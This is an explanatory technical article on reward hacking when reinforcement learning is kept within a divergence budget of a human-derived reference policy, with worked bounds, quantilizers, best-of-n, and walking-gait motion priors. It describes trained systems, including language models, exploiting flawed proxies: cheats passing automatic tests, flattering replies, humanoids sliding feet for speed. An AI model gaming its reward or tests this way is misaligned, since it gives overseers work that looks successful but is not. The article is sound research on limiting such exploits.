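# Proxy exploitation within a small divergence from human-derived behavior

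## Proxy rewards, human-derived reference policies and divergence budgets

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts according to a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. An action might be a torque at a simulated knee or the next word of a reply. Training makes actions more probable when they lead to a high numerical score, the reward. Designers can seldom express everything they want, the *true objective*, as a number, so the reward they supply is usually a stand-in, the *proxy reward*. Reward hacking happens when training finds an *exploit*, behavior that raises the proxy reward without a matching gain in the true objective.

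A common safeguard keeps the trained policy close to a *reference policy* whose behavior comes from people. The *divergence budget* is the total distance that training may put between the two. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, accept that even when this safeguard works, it rules out the best policies to avoid catastrophic ones.

### Two running cases

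Designers might want a simulated humanoid, a jointed body in a physics simulator, to learn a stable walking gait that would work on a real floor. Forward speed is easy to score, so they use it as the proxy. But a body can also move fast by flailing or hopping, and Cohen and colleagues recall an attempt at a walking reward that ended in "crazy locomotion". Motion capture supplies some of what the speed score leaves out. Cameras record people walking, engineers convert the recordings to the proportions of the simulated body (a step called retargeting), and a controller learns to reproduce the result. This controller is the reference policy, and further training for speed has to stay near it. In this field, the closeness term is often a score from a classifier that separates recorded from simulated motion, but it serves the same purpose.

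The language-model case starts from a base model, a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of human writing. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tuned such a model with rewards learned from human judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied a version of the method to summarizing Reddit posts. People pick the better of two summaries of the same post. A separate network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices and can then score any summary. Reinforcement learning tunes the summarizer to raise that score, which is the proxy. The true objective is how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who reads only the summary, and the reference is a model trained to imitate summaries written by people.

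Even the human choices are a proxy. Ziegler and colleagues warn that testing a model on the same labelers who trained it shows that the model fits those labelers well, but not whether their judgments capture what matters. The reference policy's output can also differ from human writing. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reference policy is most often a model already tuned to follow instructions, and sometimes a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning.

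### Why staying close might help

The policy is kept close to human-like behavior in the hope that the proxy is roughly right there. A learned reward model is trained on samples from the reference policy or policies like it, so its scores for very different outputs are extrapolations. Stiennon and colleagues give avoiding such extrapolation as one of two purposes of their closeness term. The other is to keep the policy exploring and stop it from collapsing onto a single kind of output. Hand-written rewards work similarly. For example, speed is a fair sign of competent walking among the gaits people produce, but a poor one among all the motions a simulator permits.

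Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, formalize this hope by defining a proxy as a reward that correlates positively with the true reward across the situations and actions that the reference policy visits. One of their examples is traffic control, where average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes because the two go together in ordinary human driving. But a correlation is an average over what the reference policy usually does. If a reward model gives its highest score to one worthless kind of reply that the reference policy produces once in a million samples, that error barely lowers the correlation. The hope therefore also requires that staying close to the reference policy prevent training from making such rare behavior common, and whether it does depends on how one measures closeness.

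### KL divergence and the nat

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a new policy $\pi$, a reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and possible outputs $y$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The divergence is the average log ratio of an output's probability under the new policy to its probability under the reference policy, with outputs weighted by their probability under the new policy. It is zero when the policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which corresponds to a probability ratio of $e$ (about 2.72) and equals about 1.44 bits.

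Cohen and colleagues interpret the KL divergence in terms of an observer who watches some behavior and has to work out which of the two policies produced it. If the new policy did, the KL divergence is the expected amount of evidence that it did.

A footstep with two possible actions makes the arithmetic concrete. The reference plants the foot cleanly 90% of the time and lets it slide 10% of the time. After training for speed, the humanoid does each half the time:

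$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1} \approx -0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 \text{ nats}.$$

Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 0.37 nats instead, so KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners call it one. The order also matters for safety. With the new policy first, as above, KL heavily penalizes training that makes behavior common when the reference policy rarely produces it. With the order swapped, KL mostly penalizes abandoning behavior that the reference policy often produces, which matters less when the concern is new and strange behavior. Other divergences, such as chi-squared, penalize these changes differently.

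If a policy can take an action that has zero probability under the reference, its divergence from the reference is infinite, so no finite budget permits that action. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, makes this point about language models. This matters little in practice, because a standard language model assigns every token a nonzero probability.

### Nats per token and nats per episode

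An episode is one complete run, such as a whole reply or a walk across the room. Its probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's probabilities. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, and the logarithm turns the remaining product into a sum. The divergence for the episode is therefore the expected sum of the divergences at each step. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) adds the condition that later steps count as much as earlier ones, as they normally do for language models.

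A divergence can seem much smaller when quoted per token or per action than when quoted as a total. Ziegler and colleagues set a target of 8 nats for some runs in which the model wrote 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. At that rate, a reply of 1,000 tokens would total about 333 nats. A humanoid controller that acts 30 times a second and diverges from its reference by only 0.01 nats per action accumulates 18 nats in a minute.

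A per-token average also hides when the departure happens. Ten nats over 256 tokens is about 0.04 nats per token, which sounds like a slight, even shift. But almost all of the ten nats could fall in the first few tokens, if these commit the text to an odd course that the reference would then continue with no further divergence. Cohen and colleagues advise people who tune language models to think in totals for this reason. It is easy to think per token instead, because the penalty usually applies at every token while the reward model scores only the finished response.

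### Penalty weights and hard caps

Designers can enforce closeness in two ways. A hard cap maximizes the proxy reward subject to $D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le B$, where $B$ is the budget. A penalty subtracts the divergence from the reward and maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the weight $\beta$ is a price in units of reward per nat. Most systems that learn from human feedback use the penalty. Its exact optimum has a simple form, which *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) derives: multiply the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

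Suppose the speed proxy gives the sliding step 1 point and the clean step 0, and $\beta$ is 0.455. Then $e^{1/\beta}$ is 9, so the odds of sliding go from 1:9 to 1:1, which is the half-and-half policy from before. A cap of 0.51 nats gives the same policy. For a fixed reward and a finite set of outputs, every cap that binds has a weight $\beta$ that gives the same policy.

A penalty sets how much reward is deducted per nat of divergence but doesn't limit the total divergence, so it behaves differently from a cap when the reward is larger than the designers expected. If the sliding step scores 2 points, the humanoid under the same penalty now slides 90% of the time and the divergence rises to 1.76 nats. Under the cap, it still slides half the time.

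A penalty guarantees a maximum divergence if the reward has an upper limit, but not otherwise. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies rewards from an automatic checker that either accepts an answer (1) or rejects it (0). It assumes that training starts at the reference and follows exact gradient ascent, so reward minus penalty never falls. The penalty therefore never exceeds the reward gained, and the divergence is at most $(1-p_0)/\beta$, where $p_0$ is the reference's acceptance rate and $\beta$ is the penalty coefficient. With $p_0 = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that is 8 nats.

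Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same penalty weight could end at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they set a target divergence and adjusted the weight during training, raising it by up to 2% per update when the divergence was above the target and lowering it when below. Cohen and colleagues found that a fixed penalty became negligible compared with the reward once the policy learned a high-scoring strategy, so they built a policy network that takes the permitted divergence as an input and cannot exceed it.

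### Three grades of exploitation

"The proxy went up and the result was bad" can mean several things. Suppose the reference summarizer scores 50 on true quality, and training on a perfect reward with the same budget would bring it to 70.

If training on the proxy brings it to 60, the exploit has caused a *forgone gain*. Users have a better summarizer than before, but a worse one than the same budget allowed. Researchers can measure this loss only where they know the true reward, because they need to know the best result available at each budget. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, make the same comparison without a budget. They call a reward misspecified if the best policy for it falls short of the best policy for the true reward.

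If the proxy score rises while true quality stays at 50, there is *no gain*. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies an extreme version in which the proxy reward grows without limit while true utility ends no higher than the base model's.

If true quality drops to 40, the result is a *net loss*, and the designers would have done better to keep the reference policy unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term "reward hacking" for this case. They argue that a mediocre outcome does not obviously deserve the name, so a definition needs a threshold, and the reference policy is a natural one. The term covers net losses of any size, including a fall to 49 and a fall to 5, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

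*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives an older definition, under which a proxy is unhackable if no change from one policy to another can raise expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward. A proxy fails this test if its score keeps rising while a summarizer's true score peaks at 65 and then falls to 60. The summarizer still beats the reference, so this is overoptimization without a net loss. The test is very strict because, as Laidlaw and colleagues describe the result, a proxy passes only if it is a rescaled copy of the true reward.

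Keeping a policy close to the reference does not by itself prevent it from gaining proxy reward while losing true reward. Expected reward is linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If the proxy and true rewards differ in more than scale, and the reference gives every action some probability, then some shift in those frequencies raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. A small enough shift fits within any nonzero divergence budget, so such policies exist arbitrarily close to the reference. This does not establish whether training on the proxy would produce one of them.

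### What counts as a small budget

Whether a divergence budget of ten nats is large depends on how improbable the exploit is under the reference policy. If the reference shows a behavior with probability $q$, a policy that always shows it must diverge by at least $\ln(1/q)$ nats. That is 2.3 nats for a one-in-ten behavior and 6.9 for one in a thousand. Ten nats is enough to always produce any behavior that the reference shows at least once in about 22,000 episodes. An exploit that occurs once in a billion episodes would need nearly 21 nats to happen every time, so a budget of ten could make it happen only part of the time.

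The divergence an exploit requires depends on how probable the whole class of behavior is under the reference policy. Any particular 100-token reply is extremely improbable, but replies that flatter the user form an enormous set whose total probability may be considerable. How odd a single sample looks is therefore a poor guide to how much divergence the exploit required.

Moya and colleagues reach the corresponding conclusion for their checker. A bound on KL limits how far an exploit's probability can move from its value under the reference, so it guarantees a small probability only if both that value and the bound are small. The penalty also doesn't favor correct answers over exploits that score equally well. In the exact optimum that *Wrong the Same Way* derives, two outputs with the same reward keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference. Suppose that on some task the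 reference passes an automatic test 10% of the time, 8% with correct answers and 2% with cheats. Training that pushes the pass rate to nearly 100% yields about 80% correct answers and 20% cheats, at a KL divergence of roughly 2.3 nats. With a perfect reward, the same divergence would have allowed about 97% correct answers. Correct answers and cheats both become ten times as frequent, so the grade is a forgone gain, because the policy improves on the true objective but by less than it would have with a perfect reward.

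## How far a fixed divergence budget lets behavior change

A cheat that already makes up 2% of a model's answers needs little divergence to become common. It is harder to hold back behavior that the designers have never seen with a divergence budget. If the reference policy produces an exploit once in a million episodes, a budget of one nat of KL divergence for the whole episode is enough to bring the exploit to 9.5% of episodes. That budget looks strict next to the 8 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for some 24-token outputs.

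### How common a rare exploit can become

To see where that number comes from, sort all possible episodes into two bins, the exploit and everything else. Merging outcomes into bins never raises the KL divergence. It leaves the divergence unchanged if the new policy keeps all the other episodes in their old proportions. So the cheapest way to raise the exploit's probability from $d$ to $p$ is to scale everything else down evenly, and the cost in nats is

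$$p\ln\frac{p}{d} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-d}.$$

When $d$ is one in a million and $p$ is 0.095, the first term is about 1.09 and the second about −0.09. No simple formula gives $p$ for a chosen budget, but the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a computer can solve for it numerically.

KL allows such a large change because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The exploit has become 95,000 times as common, but the logarithm of 95,000 is only 11.5, and that value enters the average only for the 9.5% of episodes where the exploit occurs.

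*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that if the KL budget $B$ stays fixed while $d$ shrinks, the highest probability the exploit can reach is of order $1/\log(1/d)$, meaning it stays within constant factors of that expression. This is because $p\ln(1/d)$ dominates the divergence in the formula above when $p$ is small, so $p$ is roughly $B/\ln(1/d)$. For a budget of one nat and a $d$ of one in a million, this approximation gives 7.2%, somewhat below the exact answer. Russo states the lemma for a single decision, but it also covers whole episodes if each possible episode counts as one action.

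The same lemma gives a very different answer for the *chi-squared divergence*,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)^2,$$

which is the variance, under the reference, of the ratio between new and old probabilities. The humanoid that went from sliding on 10% of its steps to sliding on half of them has a chi-squared divergence of 1.78. With two bins the formula reduces to $(p-d)^2/(d(1-d))$, so a budget of $B$ allows a probability of $d + \sqrt{B\,d(1-d)}$. That is of order $\sqrt{d}$. A budget of 1 lets the one-in-a-million exploit reach 0.1%. The policy that reached 9.5% on one nat has a chi-squared divergence of about 9,000.

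A cap on the probability ratio is stricter still, since it prevents any outcome from becoming more than a set number of times as probable as before. If that number is $e$, the log ratio cannot exceed one nat for any episode, whereas a KL budget of one nat limits only the average. Under this cap, our exploit's probability can reach only 0.00027%. Total variation, the largest change in the probability of any event, is far more permissive. A budget of 0.1 lets any exploit's probability rise by ten percentage points, however rare it was.

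| Exploit's probability under the reference | Maximum under one nat of KL | Maximum under a chi-squared of 1 | Maximum under a ratio cap of $e$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 11% | 2.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 1.0% | 0.027% |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.10% | 0.00027% |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.0032% | 0.00000027% |

When an exploit's probability in the reference policy falls from one in a million to one in a billion, its maximum probability under a fixed budget falls by a factor of 1,000 with the ratio cap, 32 with chi-squared, and 1.6 with KL. Designers therefore gain little by making an exploit rarer in the reference policy if a KL budget is the only constraint on it.

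Setting all three budgets to 1 is not quite a fair comparison, because a chi-squared divergence of 1 implies a KL divergence of at most 0.69 nats. This matters little here, because a KL budget of 0.69 nats would still let the one-in-a-million exploit reach a probability of 6.8%.

*Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) studies learning a classifier from positive examples alone, but it uses a condition that also applies here and covers the stricter budgets. The condition requires every event's new probability to be at most a constant times its reference probability raised to the power $1/k$. A ratio cap is the case $k=1$, and a bounded chi-squared divergence implies the case $k=2$. A KL budget doesn't imply the condition for any $k$, because it can let an event with reference probability $d$ reach a probability on the order of $1/\log(1/d)$,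 which shrinks more slowly than any positive power of $d$.

All of these figures are ceilings. Training reaches the KL ceiling only if the proxy's scores separate the exploit from all other behavior, for example by giving the exploit one score and everything else a lower one. Under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, the exploit has to outscore the rest by about 11.6$\beta$ to appear in 9.5% of episodes. If $\beta$ is 0.05, that lead is 0.58 points. A lead of 0.69 points would put the exploit in half of all episodes, so an additional error of about 0.11 points in the proxy's score can raise its frequency from 9.5% to 50%.

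### Three bounds on the change in an average score

Most questions about a trained policy concern an average, such as mean speed, mean summary quality, or mean harm. Let $s$ be any score of an outcome, and let $\Delta$ be its average under the new policy minus its average under the reference. Three inequalities limit $\Delta$, each under a different assumption about the distribution of $s$ under the reference.

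**Pinsker's inequality** needs a bounded score. Start with the two-bin cost as a function of $p$. It is zero at $p=d$, its slope there is zero too, and its second derivative is $1/(p(1-p))$, which is never below 4. So the cost is at least $2(p-d)^2$. This holds for every way of sorting outcomes into two bins, which makes the total variation between the policies at most $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. A score whose lowest and highest values differ by $R$ can move by at most $R$ times the total variation, so

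$$|\Delta| \le R\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}.$$

For the humanoid's sliding steps, where the KL divergence was 0.51 nats, Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of 0.505, fairly close to the actual change of 0.4. From two nats upward, it no longer constrains a bounded score, because it allows a change as large as the score's whole range. At ten nats, for example, the bound for a score between 0 and 1 is 2.24. A different inequality, due to Bretagnolle and Huber, replaces $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$ with $\sqrt{1-e^{-D_{\mathrm{KL}}}}$, and *On $f$-Divergences* (2018) gives 1.594 nats as the point where it becomes the better of the two. This bound stays below 1 at any finite divergence, but at ten nats it is already 0.99998, so the improvement is mostly formal.

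Pinsker's inequality also does not depend on how rare the behavior was originally. With a budget of one nat, it allows the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit to rise by up to 71 percentage points, while the exact two-bin calculation allows a rise of only 9.5 points.

**The entropy inequality** drops the requirement that the score be bounded. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considers that requirement unrealistic for learned reward models, since their last layer outputs a number with no upper or lower limit. For any function $f$ of the outcome,

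$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^f].$$

To prove the inequality, we multiply each reference probability by $e^f$ and rescale to get a new distribution. The KL divergence from $\pi$ to that distribution cannot be negative, and writing it out gives the inequality.

Now suppose that the score is Gaussian-like under the reference. In exact terms, with $\mu$ for its mean, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{t(s-\mu)}]$ is at most $e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$ for every $t$. A Gaussian score with standard deviation $\sigma$ meets this condition with equality. Putting $f = t(s-\mu)$ into the inequality, with a KL budget of $K$ nats, gives $\Delta \le K/t + t\sigma^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and the best choice of $t$ gives

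$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

A budget of half a nat allows a gain of up to one $\sigma$, two nats allow up to two, and eight nats allow up to four. Doubling the largest possible gain takes four times the budget. The bound is attainable when the score is Gaussian, because shifting a Gaussian by $\delta$ gives a divergence of $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$ nats. Mroueh concludes that the square-root growth follows from the tails of the reward under the reference, and that no training algorithm could beat it.

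Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, apply the same argument to the true reward. In their model, responses have independent Gaussian true rewards, and a policy chooses among them using people's comparisons. The policy's gain in true reward cannot exceed $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, however good the comparisons are. A small budget therefore limits the benefit of a perfect proxy by the same formula that limits the damage from a bad one.

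The bound is useful only if extreme scores are rare enough under the reference. If they are too common, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{ts}]$ is infinite, and the entropy inequality, though still true for any score, gives no finite bound at any divergence budget above zero.

**The Cauchy–Schwarz bound** asks for less, only that the score have a finite standard deviation under the reference, and it charges in chi-squared instead of KL. Write $w$ for the ratio of new to old probability. Then $\Delta$ is the reference average of $(w-1)(s-\mu)$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits an average of products to the root mean square of one factor times that of the other:

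$$|\Delta| \le \mathrm{sd}_{\text{ref}}(s)\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, apply the bound to the error of a learned reward model. Their simulated robots plan by drawing random action sequences around a policy cloned from demonstrations, then favoring the sequences that the reward model rates highly. If the score $s$ is the proxy minus the true objective, the true gain is at least the proxy gain minus the error's spread times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Only the spread of the error matters, because an error that inflates every plan's rating equally doesn't change which plans the robot favors.

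No smaller bound holds if we know only the spread. Bakshi and Bose identify the worst case, in which the reward model overrates each plan in exact proportion to the extra weight the planner puts on it. This resembles ordinary optimization, where a planner puts extra weight on plans because the model rates them highly. The guarantee rules out a true loss until the error term exceeds the proxy gain.

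### Applying the bounds to the true objective

The three derivations do not depend on $s$ being the proxy. If $s$ is the true objective instead, they limit how far true performance can fall, however bad the proxy is and however the policy was trained. For example, a policy within 0.01 nats of the reference cannot lose more than 0.07 in true utility if that utility lies between 0 and 1.

However, the budget must be tiny for Pinsker's inequality to guarantee a small loss. Limiting the loss to 1% of the range requires a total divergence of at most 0.0002 nats. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* shows that the exact two-bin formula is much tighter for small probabilities, so it gives a better guarantee when the reference policy already performs well. For example, if a humanoid falls in 1% of its walks, the exact formula shows that it can fall in at most 2.7% after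 a change of 0.01 nats, while the bound from Pinsker's inequality is 8.1%.

A guarantee of this kind caps the size of a net loss, but the policy may still show no gain or a forgone gain.

A small divergence budget is much less reassuring when rare catastrophes are possible. Suppose that ordinary walks differ in value by a unit or so, but in one walk in a million the robot injures a bystander, which loses a million units. The reference's expected loss from injuries is one unit per walk. True utility is still bounded, but its range is now a million units, so Pinsker's inequality at 0.01 nats allows a loss of about 70,000 units. The exact calculation gives a smaller but still serious loss. A divergence of 0.01 nats can raise the injury rate to 0.16%, and the expected loss from injuries from 1 unit to about 1,600.

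The entropy inequality doesn't help either. Its $\sigma$ has to satisfy the Gaussian-like condition for every $t$, and the smallest value that does so here is about 190,000. The standard deviation of this cost under the reference is only 1,000 units, so it can't be used as $\sigma$.

A chi-squared budget of 0.01 does better, limiting the expected harm to 101 units. A ratio cap of $e$ limits it to 2.7 units and still leaves a lot of room for ordinary behavior to change. The cap works without anyone knowing how bad the catastrophe is, because if no outcome becomes more than $e$ times as likely, the expected harm can't become more than $e$ times as large, however harm is measured.

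### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor built a decision rule, the *quantilizer*, on that property. It appeared in a 2016 workshop paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit where Taylor worked, had announced in *New paper* (2015). While a maximizer takes the action with the highest expected proxy reward, a $q$-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by expected proxy reward and draws at random from the top fraction $q$. The fraction is measured by probability under the reference policy, so a common action takes up more of the ranking than a rare one. With $q=1$ the rule reproduces the reference policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it approaches the maximizer.

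For the humanoid, a 0.1-quantilizer would sample walks from the controller built on motion capture, rank them by speed, and perform one picked at random from the fastest tenth.

The safety property is that the expected cost of a $q$-quantilizer is at most $1/q$ times that of the reference, for every cost that is never negative. The proof is short. An action wholly inside the top fraction has its reference probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ divided by $q$, because the quantilizer is simply the reference restricted to an event of probability $q$. An action on the boundary gets only the probability left over, which is no more than that. Every other action gets zero. So $Q(a) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$ for all actions, and for any cost $c(a) \ge 0$,

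$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a).$$

If the reference controller injures someone once in a million walks, the 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000.

A quantilizer also earns the most proxy reward of any policy with this guarantee. If a policy gives some action more than $1/q$ times its reference probability, a cost that falls only on that action breaks the guarantee. So any policy that satisfies the guarantee for all costs must respect the ratio cap. Under that cap, a policy earns the most proxy reward by giving each action as much probability as the cap allows, starting with the highest-ranked, which is what a quantilizer does.

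A 0.1-quantilizer is not especially conservative as measured by KL. Leaving aside boundary cases, every action it takes is exactly 10 times as likely as under the reference, so its KL divergence from the reference is $\ln 10$, or 2.3 nats. A policy limited only by that same divergence could raise the one-in-a-million exploit to 20% of episodes, while the quantilizer can raise it to at most 0.001%.

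The guarantee is relative to the reference, so it still allows up to $1/q$ times the harm the reference already does. It also weakens quickly over repeated decisions. MIRI notes that Taylor found poor behavior in repeated games. This can happen because an agent that draws from the top half at each of 20 successive decisions can make one particular sequence of actions about a million times as likely as under the reference. The cap therefore has to apply to whole episodes, for the same reason that a KL budget does.

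Taylor also worries about references whose ordinary actions have very high or very low true value. Suppose half of a trader's ordinary moves secretly gain 1,000 and half secretly lose 1,000. These hidden effects average to zero, so the trader looks harmless. If the proxy happens to rank the losing moves highest, a quantilizer picks only those. The theorem still holds, but the reference's expected cost, counting only losses, was already 500, so a bound of ten times that is not reassuring.

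Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states this condition exactly by writing the true objective as the proxy plus a hidden part. Suppose the hidden part is never positive, so the proxy never understates the true objective, and it lowers the human demonstrators' true performance by at most $k$ on average. Then a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$. The guarantee no longer holds if the hidden part can be large in both directions.

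Carey also trained approximate quantilizers on three tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, by imitating only the top-scoring human demonstrations. In one task, a simulated one-legged hopper earned proxy reward for leaning forward, while its true score measured how long it kept going and how far it got. The quantilizers achieved higher true scores than reinforcement learning on the proxy in all three tasks. The strictest selection, the top 1%, also clearly beat plain imitation on the hopper, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on a hill-climbing car and a pinball game. Pinball was the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, but that guarantee covers the worst case rather than the average, and these quantilizers only approximated the rule in the theorem.

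### The divergence cost of best-of-n

Language-model developers use a close relative of the quantilizer. *Best-of-n* draws $n$ outputs from the reference and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To find its KL cost, give each output its rank $u$ under the reference, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw has a uniformly distributed rank. The best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$, and the average of $\ln u$ under that density is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is therefore

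$$\ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The divergence is 1.84 nats for $n=16$ and 4.55 nats for $n=256$. If scores are Gaussian under the reference, the entropy inequality limits the gain at $n=16$ to 1.92 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 1.77, so best-of-16 achieves most of the gain its divergence allows.

Researchers long used the formula as an equality. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Drawing more samples can at most make the better output certain, so the divergence never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is so improbable that the $n$ draws almost never repeat one. This is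 usually true of long text, but less likely to be true of short answers.

Chi-squared divergence grows much faster with $n$ than KL divergence does. Mroueh's bound on it is $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is 7.3 for $n=16$ and 127 for $n=256$. If only the standard deviation of the proxy's error is known, the Cauchy–Schwarz bound at $n=256$ must allow the true gain to fall 11 of those standard deviations below the proxy gain. If the error is Gaussian-like, the entropy inequality reduces that to 3. Bakshi and Bose derive a similar limit for their planner, measuring divergence from the $N$ sampled plans themselves. When the planner picks the top plan, the bound must allow for up to $\sqrt{N-1}$ standard deviations of error, while the highest of $N$ Gaussian scores grows only like $\sqrt{2\ln N}$, so drawing more samples eventually destroys the guarantee.

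At the same KL, best-of-n and reinforcement learning can differ most on rare exploits. Best-of-n cannot make any output more than $n$ times as likely, because the output must first appear among the draws. Best-of-16 therefore limits a one-in-a-million exploit to 0.0016% even if the proxy scores it highest, whereas a policy trained to the same 1.84 nats could produce it 16.5% of the time. Reaching 9.5% by sampling would take about 100,000 draws per answer, for which the formula gives 10.5 nats, while a policy that raises only the exploit's probability reaches 9.5% with 1 nat.

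## Foot sliding, jitter and contact faults in human-looking gaits

Bounds based on KL or chi-squared divergence require the probability of an episode under the reference policy, which people who train walking robots seldom have. Bakshi and Bose's robots, which plan near a cloned policy, are an exception. Most projects start from recordings of people moving, which show what a body did but not how probable other movements were. Engineers therefore use a *motion prior*, a reward for resembling the recordings in a chosen set of measurements. Whether it stops a humanoid from sliding its feet to gain speed depends on which measurements it includes and how much a small mismatch reduces the reward.

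### Tracking a recorded clip

*DeepMimic* (2018) introduced a method for training simulated characters to follow a clip of recorded motion while pursuing a task, such as running in a given direction. Thirty times a second, the method compares the character with the clip's current pose and computes four scores. Each score is 1 for a perfect match and falls toward 0 as the error grows.

| Compared quantity | Score | Weight |
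|---|---|---|
| Joint orientations (radians) | $e^{-2\,\times\,\text{sum of squared errors}}$ | 0.65 |
| Joint velocities (radians per second) | $e^{-0.1\,\times\,\text{sum of squared errors}}$ | 0.10 |
| Positions of hands and feet (meters) | $e^{-40\,\times\,\text{sum of squared errors}}$ | 0.15 |
| Position of the center of mass (meters) | $e^{-10\,\times\,\text{squared error}}$ | 0.10 |

The imitation reward is the weighted sum of these scores. Training maximizes a second weighted sum, of the imitation reward and the task reward.

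All four scores measure where the body is and how it moves, but not how hard a foot presses on the floor or how much torque a knee needs, because the recorded clip contains only poses. The method has one crude rule about contact, which ends an episode early, with no further reward, if a part such as the torso or head touches the ground.

### The cost of a 3 cm foot error

If one foot is 3 cm from its position in the clip and everything else matches, the squared error is 0.0009 square meters, and the score for hands and feet is $e^{-0.036}$, or about 0.965. That score has a weight of 15%, so the imitation reward falls by 0.53%. A 3 cm error can be enough to make a planted foot slip or hover above the floor.

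The penalty is small because the exponential of a squared error is nearly flat around zero. It is 0.06% for a 1 cm error and 4.9% for a 10 cm error, and no foot error can be penalized more than 15% through this score. The penalty is also the same throughout the stride, so a 3 cm error in mid-swing, which may be harmless, is penalized as much as a 3 cm error when the foot bears the body's full weight. If a planted foot drifts steadily from 0 to 3 cm during a step, the average penalty over that step is 0.18%.

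In practice, moving a foot also changes the joint angles. *DeepMimic*'s humanoid is 1.62 m tall. If its leg is about 0.8 m long and swings from the hip to move the foot 3 cm, the hip turns by about 0.04 radians. The joint-orientation score then adds roughly another 0.2%, and the total is still below 1%.

The penalty for jitter can be just as small. A joint that trembles by 0.01 radians, about half a degree, ten times a second reaches accelerations of almost 40 radians per second squared. This could strain a real motor, but it lowers the imitation reward by only about 0.2%.

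If a designer weights imitation and task equally, a 3 cm foot error increases the total reward if it raises the task score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by only slightly more than 0.005. *DeepMimic* doesn't show that sliding raises the task score by this much.

### Adversarial motion priors

Tracking requires a target pose for every moment, which is awkward for a robot that has to choose its own path. *AMP* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) replaced the target pose with a classifier called the *discriminator*, a neural network that takes two consecutive moments of motion and outputs a number $D$. Training pushes $D$ toward 1 for recorded motion and toward −1 for motion from the policy. For each moment, the discriminator receives the linear and angular velocity of the pelvis, the rotation and velocity of every joint, and the positions of the hands and feet relative to the pelvis.

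The discriminator minimizes a least-squares loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(D-1)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[(D+1)^2\big],$$

plus a gradient penalty that discourages its output from changing sharply around recorded samples. The policy then earns a style reward for each transition,

$$r_{\text{style}} = \max\big[0,\; 1 - 0.25\,(D-1)^2\big],$$

which is 1 when $D$ is 1, 0.75 when $D$ is 0, and nothing when $D$ is −1. The policy and the discriminator train together, so the discriminator keeps adapting to the policy's latest motion.

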